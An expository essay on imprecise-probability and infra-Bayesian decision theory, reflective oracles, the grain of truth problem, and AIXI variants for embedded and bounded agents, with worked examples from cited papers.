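The idea of representing belief by a set of probability distributions is much older than infra-Bayesianism. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended it in 1980, and in 1991 the statistician Peter Walley published a general theory of how people with such beliefs should price bets. A credal set is a set of distributions that includes its boundary and every weighted average of its members. Uncertainty about which distribution is right, when no weights are assigned to them, is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

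Suppose someone knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. Judging by the worst case, she will pay up to £0.40 for a ticket that returns £1 on heads, but she will not sell one for less than £0.60. Her prices for tails are the same. Her two buying prices add up to only £0.80, but a bookmaker cannot exploit this with a Dutch book, because she will not sell at those prices.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives an example in which this caution helps. A powerful predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and chooses one to ask Bob. Bob can decline to bet. If he bets, he gains $1.10 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. He would get both questions right only a quarter of the time. In every other case, Omega can pick one he will get wrong, so betting loses him an average of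 $0.475 per round.

Bob is a Bayesian with a single distribution over the answers and Omega's choice, and he assumes that his own answer affects neither. Under any such distribution, either "always yes" or "always no" is right at least half the time, so Bob expects to gain at least $0.05 and never sees a reason to decline. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers the set of all these distributions. For any two answers she plans to give, the set includes a distribution under which Omega picks a question she will get wrong, so she declines.

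Bob could also protect himself by allowing that Omega's choice might depend on his answer, though Gelb considers this an odd causal structure. If Ingrid has a coin that Omega cannot predict, answering at random would be better than declining, because it would gain her $0.05 on average under every distribution in her set.

### Keeping plans consistent

Infra-Bayesianism adds to these older theories a way of learning and acting over time. Its basic object is an affine measure, or a-measure, which consists of a probability distribution $\mu$ over possible histories, a scale $\lambda \ge 0$ and an offset $b \ge 0$. If $f$ is the reward for each history, the a-measure assigns it the value

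$$a(f) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b.$$

An infradistribution $\Psi$ is a set of a-measures. In the finite case, the value of a plan is its lower expectation, the smallest of their values:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f] = \min_{a \in \Psi} a(f).$$

A single a-measure with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0 gives the ordinary expected reward.

The theory has two ways of combining hypotheses. A classical mixture gives them weights and takes the weighted average of their lower expectations. A Knightian mixture puts all their a-measures into one set and uses the lowest expectation among them. Suppose crossing a bridge is worth 10 if it is sound and 0 if it is not. A classical mixture with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 values the crossing at 9, but a Knightian mixture values it at 0. An agent can use both, for example by giving weights to hypotheses that are each a set of a-measures.

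An urn that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961 shows why a-measures need an offset. It contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Nora draws one without looking. If it is yellow, she wins £1. If it is not, a friend tells her so, and she wins £1 if she then correctly names its colour. Before the draw, her chances of winning are:

| Contents of the urn | Plan to name red | Plan to name black |
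|---|---|---|
| 60 black, no yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| No black, 60 yellow | 1 | 2/3 |
| Worst case | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The other possible mixtures lie between these two, so they do not affect the worst case. Nora should plan to name black. Now her friend tells her that the ball is not yellow. If she conditionalizes each distribution separately, her chances become:

| Contents of the urn | Name red | Name black |
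|---|---|---|
| 60 black, no yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| No black, 60 yellow | 1 | 0 |
| Worst case | 1/3 | 0 |

She now prefers red, although her plan already covered this situation. Updating the distributions separately ignores that "not yellow" was certain under the first and had a probability of only 1/3 under the second. It also leaves out the money she would have received under the second if the ball had been yellow.

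The infra-Bayesian update keeps both pieces of information. Let $L$ be 1 on histories that agree with the observation and 0 on the others. Each a-measure then changes as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \bigl(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)f]\bigr).$$

The first part keeps only the probability of histories that are still possible, and the expected reward from the others is added to the offset. The first distribution keeps a scale of 1 and an offset of 0, while the second now has a scale of 1/3 and an offset of 2/3. On the second, naming red is worth $\tfrac13 \cdot 1 + \tfrac23 = 1$ and naming black is worth $\tfrac13 \cdot 0 + \tfrac23 = \tfrac23$. These are the values in the first table, so Nora still prefers black. A final step shifts and rescales all the a-measures together so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1.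 This step has no effect here and never changes which plan is best. With a single distribution, the procedure reduces to conditionalization.

Staying consistent makes Nora's choice after hearing "not yellow" depend on a prize that she can no longer win. If a yellow ball had paid nothing, her best plan would have been to name red, which guarantees a 1/3 chance of winning. Her update also requires a reward function, so the theory doesn't separate what she believes from what she wants.

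Kosoy told Filan that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already published an equivalent update rule in different mathematical terms. She and Appel contributed the formulation with a-measures, the link to reinforcement learning and its regret bounds, and the application to problems where the environment predicts the agent.

### What an agent can guarantee

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that acts over many rounds. In each round, the agent chooses an action, observes an outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A model $M$ assigns each action $a$ a set $M(a)$ of distributions over outcomes. The model is true if the actual distribution is always in the set for the chosen action. The distribution may vary within that set from round to round, even in response to what the agent has done.

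Let $v(M)$ be the highest expected reward that the model guarantees for a single action:

$$v(M) = \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[\text{reward}].$$

The agent's regret for a model $M$ after $T$ rounds is $T \cdot v(M)$ minus its total expected reward in the worst environment where $M$ is true. Several models can be true at once. Suppose one model is that the first of two slot machines pays out at least half the time, another is that the second pays out at least 70 per cent of the time, and both are true. If the agent's regret grows more slowly than $T$ for both models, its average reward must eventually be at least about 0.7.

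The method combines a forecaster with a rule for choosing actions. The forecaster is a prediction market, an idea taken partly from logical induction. Each model has a bettor that profits if the model is true and the market's forecasts fall outside the model's set. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can win more than this total, so the forecasts can't stay far from a true model's set for long. With 1,000 models, the total error over any number of rounds is at most about 12 with 99 per cent probability, on a scale where the largest possible error in one round is 1.

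A forecast can agree with a true model and still be too optimistic. If a machine always pays 0.8 and the model only sets a minimum of 0.7, the market's forecast could stay at 0.9 forever without contradicting the model. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits when the market overestimates rewards. The agent then chooses its actions at random, with probabilities that balance earning a high reward against finding out which models are wrong.

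One application of the theory is to tasks divided into episodes, with finitely many states and actions. During an episode, an adversary may choose how the state changes, within limits set by the model. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret bound after $T$ episodes grows like $\sqrt{T}$, whereas the best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. Cutting the bound on average regret per episode to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many episodes with the new bound and about 1,000 times as many with the old one. The new bound assumes a limit on the total reward in an episode. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a similar bound.

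These guarantees do not protect an agent from irreversible mistakes. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, describes two possible worlds in which the agent's first move is either A or B. In one world, A leads to the best possible reward forever and B to the worst, and in the other world these outcomes are swapped. No agent can do well in both, because it learns which world it is in only after it has moved. Appel and Kosoy avoid such cases by having every round or episode start with the same options.

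An agent can also have no regret by their definition and still lose a lot of reward. Suppose a true model guarantees a reward of 0.5, but the environment gives 0.9 until the agent first experiments and 0.5 ever after. The agent has no regret, although experimenting lowered its reward by 0.4 per round. However, measuring regret against the best action in hindsight is often too strict for adversarial problems. In some multi-step tasks, the lowest achievable regret on that measure grows exponentially with episode length.

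### The first experiments

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated choices. It stores only the a-measures at the corners of each set, since the others never determine the worst case. The update creates no new corners, so the number of stored a-measures does not grow as evidence arrives. Given a single a-measure, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian.

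In one experiment, the agent had to choose between two slot machines, or arms. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism could change the probabilities at every step, so past results could not reliably predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average payout of at least 0.4 per step. At worst, this choice averages 0.3 less per step than the first arm would. A Bayesian agent that was certain of probabilities favouring the first arm would choose that one, which can average up to 0.5 less per step than the second.

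Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities would also choose the second arm. The experiment therefore shows that Bayesian choices depend on the prior, not that a sensible Bayesian does worse. The infra-Bayesian agent also learns nothing here. It would stay with the second arm even if the first had paid more for a long time, because an adversary might be setting a trap.

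They also tested Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contained $1, and an opaque box contained $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. The agent did so whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeded 55 per cent, which is the best policy. But the researchers gave the agent the reward values and the predictor's accuracy, so the test involved neither learning nor Knightian uncertainty.

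A third experiment, the trap bandit, did involve learning. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent did not know which was which. In a risky world, the better arm also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary credences about which arm was better and Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesians that chose the arm with the higher expected reward:

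| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to high regret. Choosing the poorer arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret per step on average, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to making that choice 99 times.

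The Bayesian's failure depended on extreme overconfidence. The reported regrets imply that each pull of the trapped arm had about a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, for an average loss of 10. Avoiding that arm therefore maximizes expected reward whenever the probability of a risky world is above about 4 per cent. A Bayesian that started with a probability of 10 per cent would have been cautious too. With Knightian uncertainty, the agent did not have to choose this number, but it acted as though the risk were high even when it was 1 per cent.

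The experiments covered only small problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting changes of state. Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time, unlike the regret in Appel and Kosoy's theorems.

### Pessimism and the choice of sets

The weights in a classical mixture partly answer the objection that an agent preparing for the worst could never do anything, since something terrible might follow from any action. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.95 to an ordinary hypothesis and 0.05 to one under which anything may happen, with a worst case of 0 whatever the agent does. The second hypothesis adds zero to the value of every plan, so the agent chooses as if only the first existed. If the agent instead had Knightian uncertainty between the two hypotheses, every plan would be worth 0 and it would have no reason to prefer any of them. Someone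 therefore has to decide which uncertainties get weights, and the theory doesn't settle this.

Kosoy defends worst-case reasoning on the grounds that it guarantees the agent an expected reward at least as high as the value it calculated, provided the true distribution is in the set. Averaging over the set would turn the agent back into a Bayesian and lose that guarantee. The guarantee is a good reason to use the worst case when failure would be ruinous, but a weaker one when the agent could easily recover, because the worst-case rule prefers a certain reward of 0.50 to one that could be anywhere from 0.49 to 1.

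*Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring the sets from several training datasets, whose differences show how much the process that generates the data may vary. This works only if future variation resembles past variation. Kosoy suggests a more general way to construct the sets, modelled on the Solomonoff prior, in which programs can request symbols from an outside source about which the agent assumes nothing. A short program that alternates between printing a 1 and copying a symbol from the source would represent the hypothesis that every second symbol is a 1. Shorter programs would again have more weight, so the choice of programming language would matter here too.

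Infra-Bayesianism makes realizability a much weaker assumption but does not remove it, because at least one useful hypothesis must still be true. The set of all distributions always contains the truth, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward. Narrower sets guarantee more if they contain the truth, but they are less likely to contain it. An agent can consider wide and narrow sets together, and by Appel and Kosoy's bounds it then does about as well as the best guarantee from any set that contains the truth.

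If every informative hypothesis is false, an agent with low regret may still behave absurdly. Matolcsi gives an example from ordinary learning theory, in which an agent considers only worlds where each observation is an independent random draw. The agent takes the worse of two actions until the observations stop strictly alternating, then always takes the better one. In every world it considers, the alternation almost certainly ends soon, so its expected regret is tiny. But if the observations alternate forever, it always takes the worse action. The same can happen to an infra-Bayesian agent in a world outside all its informative sets. Matolcsi concludes that the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents are still "pretty weak", though he thinks the theory may be a step towards better ones.

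Appel and Kosoy's theorem does not apply directly even to a natural hypothesis about the digits of pi, that each uncomputed digit has at least a 9 per cent chance of being a 7. Each digit is already fixed, so its true probability of being a 7 is either 0 or 1, and the hypothesis is false for any digit that is not a 7. Logical induction handles such cases with a condition that depends only on whether a fast program could find a pattern in the digits, and a bounded version of infra-Bayesianism would need a similar one.

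The general theory also does not limit how much computation an agent can use. Finding the worst distribution in a large set can be very hard, and a prior over all programs with access to an outside source is no easier to compute than Solomonoff's prior. An imprecise hypothesis may be much simpler than a full description of the world, but nobody has shown that an agent can find and use such hypotheses efficiently in general.

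### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

So far, the agent's hypotheses have been about what it will observe. Physical laws describe things like particles and fields, so such an agent also needs a bridge rule, which translates a state of the universe into what its sensors will register. Bridge rules can be far more complicated than the laws themselves, and they also make strange hypotheses look simple. In Kosoy's example, someone throws a towel over a robot's camera. When the robot describes the world in terms of its pixels, "physics changes whenever all my pixels are black" is only slightly longer than "physics stays the same". A physicist would dismiss the first hypothesis, since a covered camera has no special place in the laws of nature.

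In 2021 Kosoy and Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism to remove the need for bridge rules. Each hypothesis describes both the universe, as seen from outside, and the outputs of computer programs. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the outputs it doesn't know. The two parts can depend on each other, so the agent can, for example, learn the result of a calculation from the number on a calculator's screen.

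The agent then works out which programs the universe is running. It supposes first that a program outputs 0 and then that it outputs 1, each time keeping only the part of its set that agrees with the supposition. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the universe is running the program. Otherwise, there is no reason to think so. Kosoy and Appel call this mathematical operation the bridge transform.

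The agent uses the same test to find itself. It knows its own source code, which determines its action for each possible series of observations. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it asks whether the universe would look different if its program responded to a red room by raising its left hand instead of its right. If so, the universe is running the program with that input, so the hypothesis predicts the observation. The agent also compares actions by supposing that its program outputs one or another. Since its uncertainty about its own output is Knightian, it can consider an action's consequences without first assigning the action a probability.

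The number of copies of an agent makes no difference in this theory. A universe that runs the program once with a given input counts the same as one that runs it 80 times. Kosoy defends this by pointing out that copies are hard to count. Two servers running the program in separate rooms seem to be two copies, but it is much less clear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors is one copy or two.

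Physicalism is less developed than the theory of regret bounds. Kosoy and Appel's article did not define the simplicity prior the agent would need, though Kosoy thinks this would not be difficult. The published theory also does not allow an agent to prefer that a computation not run, so an agent that valued experiences as computations could not assign negative value to suffering.

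## Reasoners that must model themselves

A Bayesian agent has to assign a probability to its own output, which is difficult when the world contains other reasoners that respond to what the agent will do. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave its output open without assigning it a probability.

### Two players who simulate each other

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each has a copy of the other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, the first runs the second's code, which runs the first's code, and so on without end, so neither ever makes a choice.

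Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that a better method of prediction would not help. Suppose the first player is going to choose heads. If the second player can predict this, it will choose tails. If the first can predict that in turn, it will also choose tails, which contradicts the assumption. The same problem arises if we assume the first player chooses tails. Even a device that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs would not help, because it could not in general predict programs that use the same device.

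MIRI's example of a mapmaker raises a similar problem. Only the mapmaker is trying to predict anything, but publishing the map makes its prediction false, because readers build a different road from the one it shows.

Game theory allows players to randomize. If both players toss fair coins, each can know the other's strategy exactly and still have no better response. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player could gain by changing only their own. The theory identifies these equilibria, but it doesn't explain how programs that reason about each other would arrive at them. It also treats the players as separate from the rest of the world, although real players are physical objects within it.

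### The grain of truth problem

Players could instead start out uncertain about each other and learn by conditionalization. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied games that repeat forever, in which players know their own payoffs and see each other's moves. They proved that Bayesian players eventually play approximately as in some Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. A prior that meets this condition is said to contain a grain of truth.

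This condition is hard to meet because a player's best strategy depends on their prior. To meet it, a class of strategies must contain the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Finding a large class with this property is the grain of truth problem.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For every round $t$, the class contains a strategy that cooperates until round $t$, or until the opponent defects if that is sooner, and then defects forever. It also contains the strategy that never defects first. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent is using, one of them is a best response.

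Adding tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, breaks the property. Suppose a patient player thinks the opponent will probably defect from round five onwards but may be playing tit for tat. The player's best plan can be to defect in round five, then go back to cooperating if the opponent cooperated in that round. No strategy in the class does this. Adding this plan to the class changes the opponent's best response, which may require another addition, and so on.

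The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is too large for a prior to give each member a positive probability. A prior can give each computable strategy a positive probability, but a best response to such a prior is generally not computable.

### An oracle that answers questions about itself

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program might be unable to answer. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano give every program access to the same reflective oracle. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine $M$ outputs 1 greater than $p$?", where $M$ may toss coins and consult the oracle too. If $M$ is sure to halt and output 0 or 1, the rules are:

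- If the probability is above $p$, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is below $p$, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

A machine can query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2 and then do the opposite, outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, the machine outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

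- If $1-q$ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then $q$ would be 1 and $1-q$ would be 0, which is a contradiction.
- If $1-q$ were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then $q$ would be 0 and $1-q$ would be 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If $1-q$ is exactly 1/2, then $q$ is 1/2 too, and the rules allow this.

The oracle must therefore answer this question by tossing a fair coin. If the threshold were 0.7, the oracle would have to answer yes 30 per cent of the time.

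Road builders could behave like this machine by asking the oracle whether they are more likely to build the northern route than the southern one, then building the less likely one. They would build each with probability 1/2, and a mapmaker could forecast this correctly. This works only because the oracle gives them just a yes or a no, and its answer is random at the threshold itself. If the builders could read the exact number 0.5 and had a fixed response to it, as the night watchman has to his credence, no forecast would be right. By trying one threshold after another, a program can estimate another program's probabilities to any desired accuracy, but it can never confirm that one of them is exactly 1/2. Logical induction has a similar restriction, requiring traders' orders to change continuously with prices.

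A reflective oracle also does not solve the halting problem. If a machine might run forever, its probabilities of outputting 0 and 1 may sum to less than 1, and the oracle can assign the missing probability to either output. A yes from the oracle may therefore depend on what the machine does or only on how the oracle assigned the missing probability. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can decide halting correctly for every choice of reflective oracle.

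The original proof that reflective oracles exist uses a fixed-point argument and does not show how to construct one. Leike and colleagues give a construction that works in stages. At stage $k$, the algorithm takes the first $k$ questions from a list of all questions and tries assigning each a probability of "yes" that is a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It runs the machines in those questions for $k$ steps and rejects any assignment that already breaks the rules. If no refinement of the current assignment passes the next stage, the algorithm backtracks. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the algorithm backtracks to any given stage finitely often and the answers eventually settle, which makes the resulting oracle limit computable.

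### Players who share an oracle

An agent with two options can choose between them by asking a single question. Let $u_1$ and $u_0$ be the expected utilities of the options, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2},$$

which is above 1/2 exactly when option 1 is better. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and acts on the answer. The agent never has to run its opponent's code, so there is no endless loop. In Matching Pennies, the oracle's answers can be consistent only if each player chooses heads with probability 1/2.

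Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. If two drivers have to pick a side of the road, one oracle makes both keep left and another makes both keep right, so drivers who share an oracle have coordinated before they meet. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) admit that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify, but speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture.

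Leike and colleagues use reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. Their class of hypotheses contains every environment that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can generate. A weighted mixture of these environments also belongs to the class, and a program with the same oracle can follow an optimal policy for the mixture. So an agent that plans as AIXI does, but over this class, can share a world with equally powerful agents and still have the true environment among its hypotheses. AIXI's own hypotheses don't include a world with other agents as powerful as itself, because AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any of those hypotheses.

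Earlier theorems had suggested that no rich class could work. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that players fail to learn to predict each other if someone adds a small random real number to each payoff. In Matching Pennies, a player has a reason to randomize only if both choices look exactly equally good, and random changes to the payoffs almost never leave an exact tie. Leike and colleagues' class avoids this result because it is countable and does not allow arbitrary real-valued payoffs. The oracle can also create an exact tie by how it assigns the missing probability of programs that never halt. This way of avoiding the result is valid, but it requires beliefs more precise than any physical player would have.

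Wyeth and colleagues give a full proof, which the 2016 paper lacked, that Bayesian players with such priors approach a Nash equilibrium when they know which game they are repeating. If they do not know the game, they may never reach one. Suppose the first player in Matching Pennies keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the time and the second one third, though each could win every time by responding to the other's pattern. If their priors, like the one Leike constructed for AIXI, imply that any change of routine would probably be ruinous, neither will change, even though both priors contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts on an environment drawn at random from its posterior, explores enough to avoid this. The probability that each player's policy is within any chosen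 margin of a best response then approaches 1, although the players may still be wrong about situations that never come up.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

AIXI's hypotheses treat its actions as given and predict only its percepts. An obvious way to place the agent inside its world is to apply the Solomonoff prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so that one program can explain both. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Its actions come from a process outside its hypothesis space, so Wyeth and Hutter assume nothing about those actions and consider the worst case.

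In the simplest environment studied, the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and then receives that same bit as its percept. For some uncomputable sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this pattern, though a person would soon notice it, and the probability they give to the whole series of copied bits falls to 0. AIXI's own mixture avoids this failure because "copy the action" is one of its hypotheses, with a fixed share of the prior.

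Normalization, which rescales the Solomonoff prior to remove its missing probability, solves this problem. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in any deterministic environment, the rescaled probability of the correct percept approaches 1, whatever actions the agent takes. So without rescaling, the agent fails because it keeps giving some probability to there being no next bit at all. It does not come to expect the wrong bit, since rescaling would not correct that.

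Wyeth and Hutter doubt that normalization also works in environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open. They also do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful sequence of actions itself, so the failure may never occur in practice. They do not prove that either version acts well or learns as fast as AIXI.

### An agent unsure of its own policy

Planning ahead requires assumptions about one's own later choices. AIXI assumes that it will always choose optimally. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead learns to predict its own behaviour. It has one mixture $\xi$ over environments and another, $\zeta$, over policies it might be following. After a history $h$, it takes an action that achieves

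$$\max_a Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h, a),$$

where $Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h, a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. The agent improves only its current choice, but its record comes to contain many such improvements, so $\zeta$ can learn to expect more of them.

Poor expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose an agent can take 0.4 now or move on to a second choice between 1 and 0. If it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it would then choose 0, it expects only 0.1 from moving on, so it takes the 0.4. It would in fact choose 1, but it never finds this out because it never reaches the second choice.

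Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI's performance, but they assumed that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among those it considers. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class of policies that satisfies this assumption. Catt and colleagues' proof also needed a technical assumption about how the agent would behave in situations it does not reach, and nobody has shown that any pair of classes satisfies it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes that technical assumption by making the agent occasionally take a random action. In the example, the agent would sometimes reach the second choice, see itself choose 1, and correct its prediction.

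Kim and Lee prove that this version eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best reward achievable from its current position, given a grain of truth. They prove the same for their own agent, which predicts its future reward directly, without a model of its environment. If each step's reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, and the margin is a tenth of the largest possible reward, their theorem requires that agent to explore on at most one step in 10,000. Neither agent ever stops exploring, so either may still fall into a trap.

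### One's own choice as evidence

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines them. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a universe that generates both its actions and its percepts. The agent's own action can then be evidence about other agents that resemble it.

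Take the prisoner's dilemma that the inductive agents played, with rewards of 0.75 for mutual cooperation, 0.25 for mutual defection, 1 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.8 that its opponent is a copy that will choose as it does, and 0.2 that the opponent will cooperate with probability 1/2 regardless. It thinks itself equally likely to cooperate or defect. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the probability that the opponent cooperates is 0.9 if the agent cooperates and 0.1 if it defects. Otherwise the probability is 0.5 either way. The expected rewards are:

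| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice counts as evidence | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| Own choice does not count | 0.375 | 0.625 |

Philosophers call the first approach evidential decision theory and the second causal decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential approach partly because it makes cooperation possible, and partly because today's large AI models also predict actions and observations together and do not easily represent causal interventions. Neither reason shows that the evidential approach is rational, and philosophers still disagree about whether it is.

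The framework leads to two new kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response given the agent's beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. An embedded equilibrium uses the actual similarities between the agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium if their hypotheses contain a grain of truth, and an embedded equilibrium under further conditions. They also assume a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent never gives probability 0 to any action or history. Without this assumption, if the agent were sure it would not take some action, the probability of a percept given that action would be undefined.

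That makes the probability well defined but not necessarily accurate. If the agent becomes 99.9999 per cent sure that it will defect, its belief about what would follow if it cooperated depends on hypotheses it has almost ruled out. The convergence theorem covers only the histories that occur, so the agent may wrongly believe for ever that its copy would defect if the agent cooperated. The agent that keeps choosing 5 because it never tests its belief about 10 has the same problem.

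Meulemans and colleagues argue that a Solomonoff prior leads an agent to expect other agents like itself. A program for a universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit agent needs to describe the agent only once. It can therefore be about 1,000 bits shorter than one for a universe with two unrelated agents of that size, which makes its prior weight about $2^{1000}$ times as large. For agents with shorter descriptions, the choice of programming language could affect the prior weights as much as this saving does.

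Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to these agents to satisfy the grain of truth assumption. They also prove that an alternative exists: the reflective universal inductor, a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself.

### Running the oracle on a physical computer

With a reflective oracle, an agent can be part of its world and still have the truth among its hypotheses. The agent is also limit computable, which is an improvement on AIXI, which is not. But Wyeth and Hutter call the agent's unlimited computation a serious limitation. In Leike and colleagues' construction, the tenth stage runs ten machines for only ten steps each, but its ten questions have about $10^{30}$ possible sets of answers. Later stages can revise any of the answers.

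The players also all share the same oracle, so the theory does not cover a small reasoner that faces a much larger one. Fallenstein and colleagues even allow the laws of physics to depend on the oracle's answers. If real physics is computable, the agent's hypothesis space still contains its laws, but no agent that uses a reflective oracle could exist. A computer could run the construction for a fixed time and act on the latest guesses, but it would then be a computable predictor, and Putnam's recipe would produce a computable sequence that it fails to predict.

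## The cost of thinking and the best program for a given machine

Unlike an agent with a reflective oracle, a physical reasoner needs time and energy to get its answers, and the chance to act may pass while it is still thinking. It therefore has to choose what to calculate and when to stop, just as it chooses what to do.

### Settling for good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon described a person selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and she must accept or refuse each before she sees the next. She sets an acceptance price, her aspiration level, and takes the first offer that reaches it. The level tends to rise when satisfactory offers are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Simon called this strategy satisficing.

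Satisficing can save a lot of work. In the middle of a chess game, the next eight moves by each player can go in about $10^{24}$ ways. Simon analyzed two midgame positions, looking for a move that led to a clearly won position rather than for the best move, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

The difficulty is deciding where to set the level. Suppose the seller will get one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be any amount from £100,000 to £200,000, and must sell by the third day. An offer on the last day averages £150,000, so on the second day she should refuse anything lower. If she follows that rule, she will average £162,500 when she reaches the second day, so on the first day she should refuse anything below that. With both rules, she will sell for about £169,500 on average. A seller who takes the first offer above £110,000 is also satisficing, but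 will average only about £155,000.

Simon derived the rule that a seller's best acceptance price equals the price she can expect from waiting. He also pointed out that using this rule requires almost complete information about the probabilities of future offers. A real seller starts high, watches the offers and adjusts, without calculating any probabilities. This is realistic, but it doesn't show that her acceptance price is reasonable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that finding a suitable acceptance level may be as hard as finding the best option. Without some way to judge that level, satisficing permits someone with low enough standards to buy the first car on the lot.

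### Counting the cost of deliberation

The statistician I. J. Good defined Type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, 1995).

Suppose one option pays a distant binary digit of pi, so 1 or 0, and another pays 0.6. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that the digit is 1 will take the 0.6 if she has to choose at once. If she computes the digit first, she expects to find a 1 half the time and collect 1, and to find a 0 half the time and collect 0.6. Her expected payoff is then 0.8, so computing the digit is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.2. For a credence of $p$, the most she should pay is

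$$p + 0.6(1-p) - \max(p,\ 0.6).$$

This calculation also took some effort. To find out whether it was worthwhile, she would have to estimate how often such calculations change her choice and by how much, and that estimate would take effort as well. The regress does little harm if each level takes much less effort than the one below, as when a few seconds of arithmetic might save a day of computing. But Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best series of computations is often harder than the original problem. For example, a chess program that worked out exactly which positions were worth examining might have no time left to examine them.

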